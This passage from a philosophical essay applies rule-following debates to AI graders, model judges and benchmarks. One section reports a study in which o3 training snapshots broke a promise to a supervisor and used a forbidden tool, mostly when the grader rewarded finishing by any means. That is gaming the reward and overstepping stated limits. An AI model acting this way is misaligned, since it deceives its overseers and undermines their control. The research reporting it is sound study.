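Judges agree much more closely about some written rules. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a language model applied a rubric to 90 cases, with two people judging each case. The two people agreed 88.9% of the time, and the model agreed with a person 86.7% of the time. In *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025), human and model evaluators who checked answers against written specifications reached a two-rater kappa of 0.86. But the five-person panels that rated conversations for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) were unanimous only about a quarter of the time.

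These figures don't show whether realists or irrealists are right, because both can accept Wittgenstein's point that measuring requires fairly constant results. A realist will treat agreement as evidence about what the specification requires. That evidence is weaker if the judges didn't reach their verdicts independently, and language models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

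Close agreement can also hide a reasonable minority. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. All 29 agreed closely where the marking regulations specified what to do. Where the regulations didn't, two examiners interpreted them one way and the third another way, and both interpretations were coherent. Twenty-two of the models gave marks in or near the range of the two examiners who agreed. Choosing a model judge because it agrees with a panel will therefore tend to favor one that follows the panel's majority.

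On the majority theory this is right, because the third examiner was wrong. A finitist would say that nobody had settled the matter, and a realist could say that the third examiner was right or that the regulations left the question open. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses a similar case, whether an ambulance counts as a "vehicle" in a park that bans vehicles. A judge who puts such a question to a language model assumes that it has one correct answer. A realist about rules doesn't have to assume this, since the facts about what people meant may not settle whether an ambulance counts.

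Developers can make model judges agree more often by showing them what people decided. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), four model judges disagreed substantially about whether AI agents had left out the right details. Every pair of judges agreed more often after seeing human verdicts on the same prompts. This is a sensible way to build a grader, but it works by making the cases less new. Once a judge has seen human verdicts on several answers to a prompt, the next answer is not much of a test of how it would apply the rule without them.

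### Siding with the grader

Højmark and colleagues studied what models do when their possible judges apply different standards. They worked with snapshots from one training run of OpenAI's o3, which had no safety training. In that run, an automatic grader scored the model's answers, and the training procedure reinforced whatever scored well. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that does what the developers want behaves the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards. To distinguish the two, the researchers had to create a case in which the developers' intentions and the grader's rewards differed.

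They made two copies of a snapshot and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that required promising a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but that could be finished only by using it. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when the grader rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

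The researchers also tested harmless style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. They averaged the results over 14 coding tests. As training went on, the snapshots increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference when it conflicted with that of users, leadership or European law. When two of those others conflicted with each other, the snapshots' choices changed little. The increase was clear on some tests and doubtful on others, so the tendency may depend a lot on the task.

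These results are awkward for the keeping-in-step view because the late snapshot was keeping in step with the grader. If the grader's verdicts are the ones that count, the model correctly applied what it had learned when it broke the promise. To call this a mistake, a defender of the view has to say that the leadership's verdicts count and the grader's don't. The idea of agreement can't justify that choice, since the model agrees with one of the two whatever it does. The defender could say, as Fenoglio would, that the grader isn't a member of the community. But people built the grader to stand in for their own verdicts, and the same problem arises with paid raters, who are human.

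A realist would say, more simply, that the developers meant the model to be honest and the grader was a poor measure of its honesty. This fits the imagined documents well, because the leadership's wishes are explicit in them. But real developers express their intentions partly through the graders they build. If a company publishes a commitment to honesty and then rewards its models for finishing tasks by any means, it has given them two sets of examples, and the realist has to say which set shows what the company meant. Most people would choose the published commitment, perhaps because the company's staff would be embarrassed to defend the rewards in public.

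### Benchmarks as old verdicts

Developers often judge a model by a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of marking the answers. Barman and colleagues contrast this with the community in Kripke's account, where a speaker is answerable to people who keep correcting her. A model under test is judged only against "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". If everyone comes to see that an old verdict was wrong, speakers can change what they say, but the better answer will still be marked as an error until somebody edits the benchmark.

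This has happened with SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems on which automatic tests accept or reject a model's solution. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and because many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The second reason makes sense only if something other than passing the tests makes a solution correct. For example, a test may require a function name that the problem never mentioned, and so reject a program that works perfectly.

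The engineers did compare the tests' results with their own judgments and prefer their own, as a defender of the keeping-in-step view can point out. But they could also run the rejected programs and see that the programs did what the problem required. They therefore had evidence to show one another before they agreed, as mathematicians did with the counterexamples in the classification of finite simple groups.

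*FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), from the coding company Cognition, instead grades a change to a program by whether the project's maintainers would merge it, that is, accept it into the code. This is close to the version of the reduction that appeals to what people would agree on. This standard catches problems that automatic tests miss, such as working code that nobody will be able to maintain. It would be less convincing as a definition of correct code. Maintainers turn down working code because they don't want the feature, and they merge code with faults that they discover later. They then say the fault was already there when they merged the change.

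### Teaching a system how people go on

In *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, Perez Escobar and Sarikaya (2024) take practical advice from Wittgenstein. They judge alignment by performance, so a system is misaligned when it carries out an instruction in a way that people didn't expect, whatever is going on inside it. People also fail to meet one another's expectations, and the words of an instruction never exclude every unwanted way of carrying it out. According to Perez Escobar and Sarikaya, people mostly do what others expect because they share a culture, belong to the same groups and have similar psychological habits.

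Perez Escobar and Sarikaya therefore doubt that developers can solve the problem by adding exceptions or by listing everything they want. If someone tells a machine to store as many oranges as possible, it may squash them. If the developers forbid squashing, it may ruin the oranges in some other way. Perez Escobar and Sarikaya recommend showing a system how people carry out commands in many different settings, and who those people are. Alternatively, trainers could tell the system whether it had done well without explaining why, since it could misunderstand the explanation too. They also suggest building different systems for different groups of users. For the temporary files, their first recommendation would mean training the agent on examples of many teams clearing out their disks, including teams in which people like Maya have come to rely on odd things.

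That seems good advice on any view about rules, since a realist also wants systems to pick up what people mean, and people do so in large part through examples. Perez Escobar and Sarikaya make their philosophical claim later, when they discuss situations that nobody foresaw. They say that no standard exists in such a situation by which carrying out a command could count as a misapplication. One of their examples is a chess tournament with a minute for each move. A player accidentally knocks over some pieces and puts them back. The rules don't specify whether the time she spends replacing them counts towards her minute.

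The chess clock is a persuasive example because the rules probably do leave that question open, but that doesn't mean they leave every unforeseen case open. If a player swallowed her opponent's queen, the organisers could tell from the existing rules that this wasn't a legal capture, even though no rule mentions swallowing. A realist can accept that the rules leave some new cases open and insist that they settle others. Maya's cache may well be one of the open cases. But if the agent had deleted the finished release along with the temporary files, nobody would have needed five reviewers to see that it had applied the instruction wrongly.

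Perez Escobar and Sarikaya also argue that people can reassess a situation when something new turns up, whereas machines only process symbols deterministically and can't improvise. Their description of machines fits current language models poorly. An agent that has read the access log can work out that somebody depends on the cache and leave it alone, even though no instruction mentioned access logs. Whether or not this counts as improvising, the agent has extended the instruction to a new case, and we can ask what would make the extension right, as we would for a person.

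The agent could also have asked the manager. If it had described the cache and she had told it to keep the file, everyone except an error theorist would say that deleting it afterwards was wrong. They would still disagree about what her reply did. A finitist would say she made a decision, while a realist would say she either explained her instruction or added to it. This disagreement hardly matters to the company, as long as the manager answers before the agent deletes the file.

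But an agent that asked about every file would be useless, since the instruction was meant to save the manager from deciding about each one. So the manager adds a second instruction, to ask whenever a case is new in some important way. Every file differs from the earlier ones, if only in its name and date, so the agent now has to judge which differences are important. The manager has thought about only a few of those differences too.
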